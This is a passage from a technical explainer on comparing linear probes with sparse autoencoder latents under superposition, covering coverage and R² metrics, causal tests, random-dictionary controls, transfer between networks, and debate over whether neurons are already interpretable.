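Someone who looked only at coverage would have preferred the random SAE by a wide margin. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the random SAE had higher coverage but the trained one had higher R². On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of images, the random SAE had a coverage of 0.87 and an R² of 0.32 on ResNet-50 activations, while the trained one had a coverage of 0.17 and an R² of 0.71.

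Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to how widely the vectors are spread. Training concentrates the dictionary on directions that occur in the data, whereas random vectors spread out in all directions and can combine into almost any vector. They also prove that if a random dictionary's cone contains a trained dictionary's cone, the random dictionary recovers every concept the trained one does. On the bird images, the random dictionary only partly met this condition. Its coverage of the trained dictionary's vectors was 0.52, well short of full containment, though the trained dictionary's coverage of the random vectors was only 0.10.

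Coverage also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. With 8,192 latents on ImageNet, raising the share of active latents from 0.12 to 10 per cent increased coverage from 0.05 to 0.96, but the amount of readable concept information hardly changed, with R² staying between 0.74 and 0.80.

A high R² can also mean little, since even a random SAE scored 0.85 on the bird images. When the researchers gave the trained SAE 8,192 latents, R² on the birds was 1.0000 at most sparsity settings, perhaps because the regression had enough latents to fit every image. A bottleneck model with random concept vectors had an R² of 0.71. R² therefore needs to be measured on new images and compared with the values for a random SAE and for random concept vectors.

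The low alignment scores are also hard to interpret because they average over all the latents. An SAE with one perfect latent for each of the 168 attributes would still score poorly if it also had thousands of latents for other things. For a particular concept, it is more useful to start from the probe and find the latent that best matches it.

### Covered but not matched

The mixed probe shows why coverage cannot establish that two directions match. In terms of the triangle's representation vectors,

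(1, 0.693) = 1.4·a1 + 0.8·a2

Both weights are positive, so a dictionary with the three true vectors covers this probe completely if one ignores the small penalty on the weights. R² is also perfect, because the probe's reading is a linear formula in the true feature values:

reading = z1 + 0.1·z2 − 1.1·z3

But feature 3 affects the probe's reading slightly more than feature 1 does, so the probe doesn't measure feature 1. The three vectors surround the origin, so their cone is the whole plane and every probe has coverage 1. For example, the cone includes −a1, the opposite of feature 1, because −a1 = a2 + a3.

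The reverse error can also occur, where coverage is below 1 even though the probe and the dictionary are both perfect. The perfect "cat" probe is (1, −0.75), and a perfect dictionary for that example contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probe lies outside their cone, and the closest vector inside it is (1, 0), so coverage is 1/1.5625, or 0.64. This happens because coverage compares the weights that read a concept with the vectors that write it, and under superposition these can point in different directions.

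The weights α are more informative than the coverage score. A single large weight would suggest one matching latent, while weights of 1.4 and 0.8 show that the probe combines two features. But the same probe also equals 0.6·a1 − 0.8·a3, which combines feature 1 with the absence of feature 3, and requiring non-negative weights excludes this description.

### Vectors that match and latents that never fire

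Bal tested whether a latent whose decoder vector matches a feature also behaves like that feature. Bal used a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions, dropping ten and storing the other 22 well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations. Each stored feature was matched with the latent whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine with it, and the match counted as a recovery if that cosine was at least 0.90.

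For each match, Bal made three measurements:

1. Activate the feature alone on 500 inputs and count how often the latent fires.
2. Set the latent to zero and measure how much the feature's output drops, relative to the average change in the other outputs.
3. Switch the latent on when the feature is absent and measure how much the feature's output rises, again relative to the others.

A well-trained SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features by the cosine test. Two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present, although their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. A worse SAE with 13 active latents recovered 18 features, and three of its matched latents never fired.

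The abstract's higher figure of up to 77 per cent comes from an earlier training run, in which 17 of the worse SAE's 22 matched latents never fired. Those 22 include poor matches, and Bal describes only one of the 17 as having a cosine above 0.90. The later counts of two in 22 and three in 18 are therefore the better guide to how often a close match fails.

All five failures had the same cause. The toy network had stored pairs of features in opposite directions, as networks in superposition often do, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. Because latent values can't be negative, the latent fired for one feature but not the other. The matching method ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both. Checking the sign would have exposed all five cases before any experiment.

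These latents could still steer the model. In the well-trained SAE, one latent never fired for a feature labelled 8, so setting it to zero had no effect on that feature. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The latent was therefore useless for monitoring feature 8 but very effective for steering it, which the cosine between the vectors could not have shown.

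A high cosine was a better sign of a causal match in the good SAE than in the bad one. Among latents that fired, the correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of the effect on the matching output was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the bad one. These figures come from one training run per SAE.

Bal then applied the method to an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Each concept's direction was the difference between the group means, and a match required a cosine of only 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired when its concept was present. The same latent was the closest one to eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

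Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions but doesn't rule out a problem with the probes. Each group has only eight examples. In the earlier example with a million features and 100 active at a time, chance imbalances between groups of this size would reduce the cosine between the mean difference and the concept's own vector to about 0.2. The small number of matches may therefore be due to noisy probe directions as much as to faults in the SAE.

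### Dictionaries built from labels

The tests so far compare a probe with individual latents. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) instead built a complete dictionary from labels and used it as a standard for evaluating SAEs on the same task.

The test uses a task that GPT-2 Small can do and that other researchers had already studied in detail. The model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" and should continue with "Anna". Three properties describe each sentence for this task: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and earlier work had identified the ones that use these properties to find the answer.

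For each value of each property, such as "the correct name is Anna", the researchers averaged the activations of the sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences, which gave one vector per value. They could then approximate any activation as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three properties. This mean-difference method works well here because the properties vary independently in the generated sentences.

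They compared this supervised dictionary with two kinds of SAE. Task SAEs were trained only on sentences of this type, and general SAEs on a large collection of web text. They ran three tests on each dictionary.

The researchers replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured whether the model still preferred the correct name. In a second test, they kept only the average activation and the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary had captured everything relevant, the model should lose its preference in this second test.

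**Control.** They tried to change one property, such as the correct name from "Anna" to "Mary", by removing a few dictionary vectors and adding others. For comparison, they replaced the original activation with one from a sentence that contained "Mary". An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the replacement. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed, since replacing all of it would always work and would not show that the dictionary separates one property from another.

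The interpretation tests checked whether each latent fired on sentences with a recognisable property, and whether editing the latents that best matched a property changed that property.

The supervised dictionary passed the reconstruction test and gave precise control. In the first version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that swapping one vector for another produced the same next word as the real activation in more than 80 per cent of cases. This figure excludes edits of the repeated name, where making no edit often gave the right answer.

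The SAEs did less well in that version, which used only the original ReLU design.

| Dictionary | Vectors changed per edit | Control over the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | Over 80 per cent agreement with the real change |
| ReLU SAE trained on the task | 2 to 6 | Could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name |
| ReLU SAE trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Noticeable only with large edits, some of which removed nearly the whole activation |
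| Gated or TopK SAE trained on the task | 2 | Close to the supervised dictionary |

The last row comes from the 2025 version, in which Makelov and colleagues added newer SAE designs and therefore softened their original conclusion that SAEs fall short of supervised dictionaries. But they set the TopK SAE to three active latents, which is the number of properties in the task. A researcher studying an unfamiliar concept would not know that number. Makelov and colleagues also don't report the same improvement for general SAEs, the kind most people download.

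In the first version, general SAEs gave much less control than task SAEs, and no more than task SAEs whose decoder vectors had stayed at their random starting values. Yet many of the general SAEs' latents had clear meanings, fired on the expected sentences, and fitted what was known about the attention heads. A latent could therefore respond to the same inputs as a labelled concept without changing the model's answer in the same way.

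Makelov and colleagues also found a concept that mattered to the model but had few latents. One attention head used both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either had a similar effect on the answer. The task SAEs, whatever their size and sparsity, learned many latents for correct names but hardly any for repeated names. The vectors for correct names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, more latents for repeated names appeared. A probe result can therefore fail to carry over to an SAE because another concept in the same place has a somewhat stronger signal.

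The supervised dictionary is a good standard only if the chosen properties match what the model computes. In this case, earlier research had already established that they do. For a concept like deception, nobody has a comparable list of properties, and building one would take much of the work that SAEs are supposed to save.

### Comparing effects in practice

Researchers could adapt the control test to compare a probe with a latent on other tasks. For a concept with matched pairs of inputs, they would insert the activation from the positive example into the model's run on the negative one and record how the output changes. They would then run the negative example twice more, adding the mean difference to the activation in one run and the latent's decoder vector in the other, and compare each change in output with the recorded one. Comparing the two edits only with each other could miss a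 failure they share.

The edits must also be of comparable size. A long vector can have a strong effect because it disrupts the model, so a researcher should record changes in unrelated outputs and test random vectors of the same length for comparison. To find out whether the model uses the concept, she should also remove the direction, since adding a direction and removing it can have very different effects, as in the toy network with opposite features.

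Detection scores can't settle whether a finding carries over, whether they match or differ. In the AxBench comparison, the best detectors were often poor at steering. Zhang and Wang list conditions for an interpretable SAE dictionary, such as one concept per latent and no duplicates, but consider them insufficient for causal use. That also depends on whether later layers use the latent's direction in the situation at hand.

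### New kinds of input

A latent that passes all the other tests may still fail them on unfamiliar data. To test the fifth claim, the researcher fixes the probe, the latent and both thresholds before she collects new inputs. She then varies one thing at a time, such as the language, topic or combination of concepts, and reports a separate score for each, because an average could hide a complete failure on one combination.

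The mixed probe would fail such a test on inputs that contain features 1 and 3, where an ideal latent for feature 1 still fires. The "living room" latent would fail such a test on French texts.

The causal results above have hardly been tested this way. Bal activated each toy feature alone, so interference between active features could not affect the results. In Bal's ranking of tests by causal strength, even a successful test of switching a latent off does not establish how the latent behaves on new kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues used only sentences that follow a few templates. The SAEs that came closest to the supervised dictionary were also trained only on those templates, so their success may not extend to names in ordinary text. General SAEs, which were trained on much more varied text, gave the least control.

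A researcher who needs both control and reliability on new inputs should repeat both the detection test and the causal test on those inputs, because a latent might still fire correctly on French text while its direction no longer affects the model's answer, or the reverse.

### Transfer between networks

A finding may also have to carry over from one network to another, for instance when a company replaces a model with a newer version. Two networks can learn the same features and store them along different directions, so a probe vector or latent from one can't simply be copied into the other.

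Superposition also makes it harder to tell whether two networks share features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) studied scores that pair neurons across two networks by how similarly they respond. Suppose each neuron in one network represents a single feature, while a neuron in the other mixes three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the mixed neuron's correlation with any single-feature neuron is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks contain the same features.

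The researchers trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network received 64 features and had eight, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost no neuron's mixture of features correlated above 0.5 with that of any neuron in the other network, even for features that both networks had learned well. When the researchers compared SAE latents instead of neurons, the networks looked much more alike if they had 16 or 32 neurons but less alike if they had eight, perhaps because the two eight-neuron networks had learned different features.

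Other common measures don't depend on individual neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that superposition distorts these as well. For a large set of inputs with uncorrelated features of equal variance, both scores are approximately

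sum over i, j of Aij·Bij, divided by √(sum of Aij² × sum of Bij²)

Here Aij is the inner product between the representation vectors of features i and j in one network, and Bij is the same inner product in the other. The formula depends only on how each network arranges the features.

Two networks with exactly the same features can score as less similar than two networks whose features differ. Suppose one network stores three features in the triangle, where each pair of vectors has an inner product of −0.5. Another stores the same three features in two dimensions, with features 1 and 2 in opposite directions and feature 3 perpendicular to both. The formula gives this pair a score of 4/√(4.5 × 5), or 0.84. Two networks that each store nine features in perpendicular directions, and share only eight of them, score 8/9, or 0.89.

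Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in larger simulations. They also derived the score for two networks that store the same m features in d dimensions along independent random directions. If d is much smaller than m, the score is about d/m. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.004, which looks like no similarity. Real networks may score higher, since training on similar data could lead them to similar arrangements.

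The low score doesn't mean that information is missing. The researchers trained small networks to compress known features and recover them. The recovered values from one network predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly until the layer became too narrow for recovery. The raw activations predicted each other much less well.

SAEs trained without labels have had more mixed results. Longon and colleagues compared image networks trained from different random starts. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons made the pairs look more alike in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet-50, but less alike in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Predicting one network's neurons generally worked better from the other network's SAE latents than from its neurons. But predicting one SAE's latents from another's usually worked worse. The researchers suspect that errors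 in the two SAEs add up.

Longon and colleagues also used image networks to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs. For the participant whose results they present in detail, replacing the network's neurons with SAE latents improved the predictions by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. This fits the idea that superposition had hidden shared features, but they acknowledge that the SAEs might have created useful new combinations instead. Liu and colleagues report that SAE latents also aligned better than raw activations in pretrained vision and language models.

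A low similarity score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that a finding about one won't hold for the other, and a high score doesn't guarantee that both represent a particular concept. To test for a concept, a researcher can use her labelled examples to train a new probe on the second network and to search that network's SAE. She can then compare how the two networks respond to the same inputs and repeat the causal test in the second, even if the vectors don't match.

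## Finding out why a probe and a learned feature disagree

Superposition is only one possible cause when a probe and an SAE latent for the same concept disagree. Faulty labels or a poor SAE can produce the same mismatch, even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. A disagreement needs explaining if the two detect different examples, or if the model's output changes differently when a researcher edits the activation with each. A low cosine between the probe vector and the decoder vector isn't enough to show a disagreement, because the best direction for reading a feature often differs from the direction the feature adds.

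A researcher can start by collecting the examples on which the probe and the SAE latent disagree and having someone relabel them without seeing either output. If the new labels mostly match the latent, the problem is probably in the probe or its training labels. If they mostly match the probe, the problem is probably in the SAE or the choice of latent.

### Six causes to check in order

| Possible cause | Test | Result to expect if it is the cause |
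|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlated labels | Refit the probe on data where the suspected property is equally common in both groups | The probe vector turns, and the detectors agree more often |
| 2. Wrong layer or token | Repeat the comparison at nearby layers and tokens | Both detectors do well, and agree, somewhere else |
| 3. A label that covers several features | Train a probe on one subtype of the concept and test it on another | The probe fails on the other subtype, which has its own latent |
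| 4. A direction missing from the dictionary | Train one probe on the SAE's reconstructions and another on its errors | The concept is hard to read from the reconstructions but easy to read from the errors |
| 5. A feature with several dimensions | Compare the mean activations for all values of the concept | The means form a curve, and several latents each cover part of it |
| 6. An SAE that has learned little | Search for the concept in a control SAE with random directions | The control's best latent does about as well |

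Checking the labels comes first because a fault in them distorts every later test, and the check doesn't require a new SAE. In the triangle example, correlations with features 2 and 3 shifted the mean difference for feature 1 from (1, 0) to (1, 0.693). Balancing those two features across the groups would restore it to (1, 0).

A latent belongs to one layer and fires at single tokens, but a probe may use another layer or an average over tokens. The researcher should therefore run both detectors on the same layer and tokens, and combine the tokens in the same way, before comparing anything else.

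To find out whether "deception" covers several features, a researcher might train a probe on lies about facts and test it on lies about intentions. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the subtypes share no feature this probe can detect, so a single latent is unlikely to match the whole label. A latent can also miss a subtype because a more specific latent has absorbed it, but in that case a probe trained on the other examples should still detect the ones the latent missed.

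If none of the six causes fits, interference becomes more plausible. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of active features, so the probe should make more errors on tokens where more latents fire. A non-linear probe trained on the same examples should correct some of these errors. Neither result is conclusive, since tokens with many active features may be harder to classify for other reasons.

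### Features that fill a plane

A feature whose values form a cycle may need two dimensions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work that found circular representations of cyclic concepts, such as days of the week and months of the year, in the language models Mistral and Llama. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, notes that linear methods can still read these representations.

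In an ideal case, the seven days would lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The projection onto Monday's direction would then be 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A probe that used this direction with a threshold of 0.8 would detect Monday perfectly, but its score wouldn't show that the days form a circle. Probes for all seven days would have vectors in a single plane, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring days.

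A straight line can separate a group of days from the rest only if those days are neighbours. A single linear probe can therefore detect the weekend but not "Monday or Thursday". Two linear readings, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), are together enough to identify any day of the week.

An SAE with enough latents could give each day its own. The latent for Monday would output

max(0, (reading − 0.62) / 0.38)

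which is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day. The reconstruction would be perfect with one active latent. A researcher who looks for "Monday" would then find that the probe and the SAE agree, while one who looks for "day of the week" would find seven latents and no sign that they belong together. An SAE with only three latents in this plane, 120 degrees apart, would need two of them for most days, so no latent would match a day well.

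Something that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, has no correct number of latents. With seven evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the average squared error is 6.5 per cent of the variance. With 14 it is 1.7 per cent, and each further doubling cuts it to about a quarter. Widening the SAE would therefore keep splitting the circle into smaller pieces. Different random seeds could also place the latents at different points, as the unstable latents in GPT-2 divided the same region in different ways. A trained SAE may divide a real circle less neatly than this calculation assumes.

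To test for a circle, the researcher averages the activations for each day and finds the principal components of the seven means. If the means lie on a perfect circle, two components explain all the variation among them, and the days appear in calendar order. If the means were instead perpendicular to each other and equal in length, the first two components would explain only a third of the variation. She then compares the probes with the whole group of day latents, for instance by using all the latents together to predict the circle's two coordinates.

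Hewitt gives a separate reason not to rely on single directions, at least for steering. In one experiment, a single vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show that probe vectors or decoder vectors behave this way. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to regard probe or decoder vectors as more natural, but accepts that some directions may be truly linear. In any case, a researcher who compares the effects of a probe and a latent should test both at several strengths.

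### What the SAE leaves out

A probe reads the whole activation, while a latent can contribute only to the part that the SAE reconstructs. Researchers call the rest "dark matter". Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model performs without it. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda broadly agreed but warned that converting a loss of accuracy into compute is difficult.

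Engels and colleagues found that much of this error can be predicted from the original activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, recorded about 247,000 activations, and fitted linear formulas to predict the error. On activations left out of the fit, the formulas usually explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length. They explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

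A linear formula can predict much of an SAE's error, so the SAE must repeatedly miss some of the same directions. Shrinkage doesn't explain this, because it would make the predicted error point along the activation, but the cosine between the two was only about 0.5. The predictable part of the error became smaller as the SAEs grew wider, which suggests that it includes features the smaller SAEs had not learned. It may also include dense features, which are active on so many inputs that a sparse code represents them poorly.

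In the middle layers, the part of the SAE error that no linear formula predicted hardly changed with SAE width. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend to ever wider SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active latents. They estimated that about 19 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained, including about 12 percentage points from non-linear error.

To find out what the non-linear error contains, they trained one new SAE on it and another on the linear error. The SAE for the non-linear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A more powerful encoder hardly reduced the non-linear error. They infer that it contains fewer undiscovered linear features than the linear error and may consist partly of non-linear combinations of features. Even so, both kinds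 of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

To test whether a concept is missing from an SAE's dictionary, a researcher can train separate probes on the original activations, the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. If the probe on the errors does nearly as well as the probe on the original activations, and the probe on the reconstructions does much worse, the dictionary probably lacks the concept. The researcher needs both results because a concept can be readable from the errors even when the SAE has learned it. For example, if a latent fires at 0.9 instead of 1, a tenth of the feature's vector remains in the error, and a probe may detect it. If the probe on the reconstructions does well but no single latent does, the SAE represents the concept across several latents.

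Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from an SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time. They set the number of latents, and the number active at a time, to match the data. The rarest features occurred about once in 300,000 inputs and the most common about once in 16. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

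When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. The layer was very crowded, with typical interference of about 0.45 against a signal of 1. That is nearly three times the interference in the earlier example with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, so recovery may be easier in a language model. But the artificial features occurred independently, and correlations between real features could make recovery harder.

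### SAEs that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether language-model SAEs that score well on common metrics have learned the right directions. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of control on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first control kept its decoder vectors fixed at random values, and the second did the same with its encoder vectors. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder vector move during training but required it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

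The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The detection score is the accuracy of the best single latent for a concept, where guessing would give 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers tried to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
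|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detection by one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The detection scores for the random decoder and random encoder come from SAEs with 225 active latents, where the fully trained SAE also scored 0.70. In a separate test, a language model used descriptions of latents to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

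These results show that accurate descriptions and a single latent's detection score are weak evidence that a decoder vector matches a feature. In the SAE with a random decoder, latents detected concepts as well as trained ones did, although their decoder vectors had learned nothing. The encoder could still learn, and a search through about 74,000 latents will also find some good detectors by chance. Finding that a latent and a probe detect the same examples therefore tells a researcher little about the latent's decoder vector.

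Reconstruction and causal editing were somewhat better tests, because the SAE with a fully random decoder scored clearly lower on both, but the soft-frozen SAE still scored close to the trained one. The editing test also involves learning which latents to change, so an SAE can score well through many latents combined, and its score is weak evidence about any single latent.

The soft-frozen decoder could change more than "close to random" might suggest. A vector that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit. Two random vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could have learned a lot about the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

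Agreement between random seeds was not used as a score, and it should be harder for soft-frozen SAEs to achieve. Suppose two decoder vectors start out perpendicular to each other and to a feature, and both turn towards the feature as far as the limit allows. Their cosine similarity is then only 0.36, well below the 0.7 that researchers usually require for a match.

A researcher can train a soft-frozen SAE with the same settings and repeat the search for her own concept. If the soft-frozen SAE's best latent detects the concept as well as the original latent does, the original match isn't evidence that training found the concept. Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so this control is practical for models of that size.

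Another control replaces the network, instead of the SAE, with one that has random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that both probes and SAEs can give plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Searching thousands of latents carries the same risk. If a probe and a latent agree as well in a network with random weights as in the trained one, their agreement may reflect patterns in the text that survive any random processing, such as which words occur.

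### The challenge from legible neurons

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned whether superposition is needed to explain polysemantic neurons. Their argument concerns the neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks in each layer that apply a non-linear function to each entry of a vector separately. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

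In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay offered as a "working hypothesis", Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and knows of no other published example.

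Cammarata also blames the illegible neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. The toy models of superposition, by contrast, packed independent features together when there were more features than dimensions.

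By contrast, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier study of the original network, reports that SAEs found curve detectors in the early layers that were not apparent from individual neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. So even when neurons are interpretable, a researcher who looks only at them may miss some features.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these cases had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. By contrast, the GPT-2 study of 2023 found good explanations for fewer than 2 per cent of neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy",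 then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

The companion study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured legibility in three ways on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has many groups of MLP neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

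- Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The researchers identified these roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.
- Written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

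The 95 per cent accuracy is the weakest of these results, as soft-frozen SAEs also scored well on a similar test. The repair test is stronger evidence because it measures whether a description captures what the neuron does in the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by repeating the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. For the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire had tested, the share of active neurons kept was about 18 per cent, not 7.8, once the count included a group of neurons that processes every token.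 These results make it less likely that a person could follow everything a large model does on one token, but they don't test whether each neuron has one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, found more support for Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for both a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and the author of the fourth Gospel. It added the name "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only if one considers its inputs alone.

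*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is still unknown whether any of this holds for the leading companies' unpublished architectures.

### If the neurons are legible

Even if Goodfire is right about MLP neurons, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, where researchers often train probes and SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there, partly because the residual stream needs more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The neuron counts in the reply to Goodfire fit this view. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, and they all add their vectors to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so those vectors can't all be perpendicular. This doesn't prove superposition, because many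 neurons could contribute to the same feature.

The narrow residual stream also affects connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even if researchers knew every feature perfectly, the features would still have to interact through this stream. Two features that never occur together could then seem strongly connected just because their directions overlap, even with a legible neuron at each end of the connection.

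If the residual stream had no superposition and the features' representation vectors were linearly independent, every feature would have a perfect linear probe, as "cat" and "happy" do in two dimensions. A probe's failures on new combinations of features would then come from its training data or the way it was fitted, and the right examples could correct them. With superposition, there may be no linear probe that reads a feature correctly in every combination, however good the training examples are.

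Probes and SAEs would still differ. Even a perfect probe would point in a different direction from its feature's representation vector if that vector overlapped with others. Correlated labels would still cause a probe to mix concepts, and sparsity would still favour absorption in an SAE.

Labels would still give an advantage if neurons replaced SAE latents. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected without labelled examples usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. A researcher whose probe and SAE disagree can therefore compare both with the model's own neurons, a third set of directions that needs no training.
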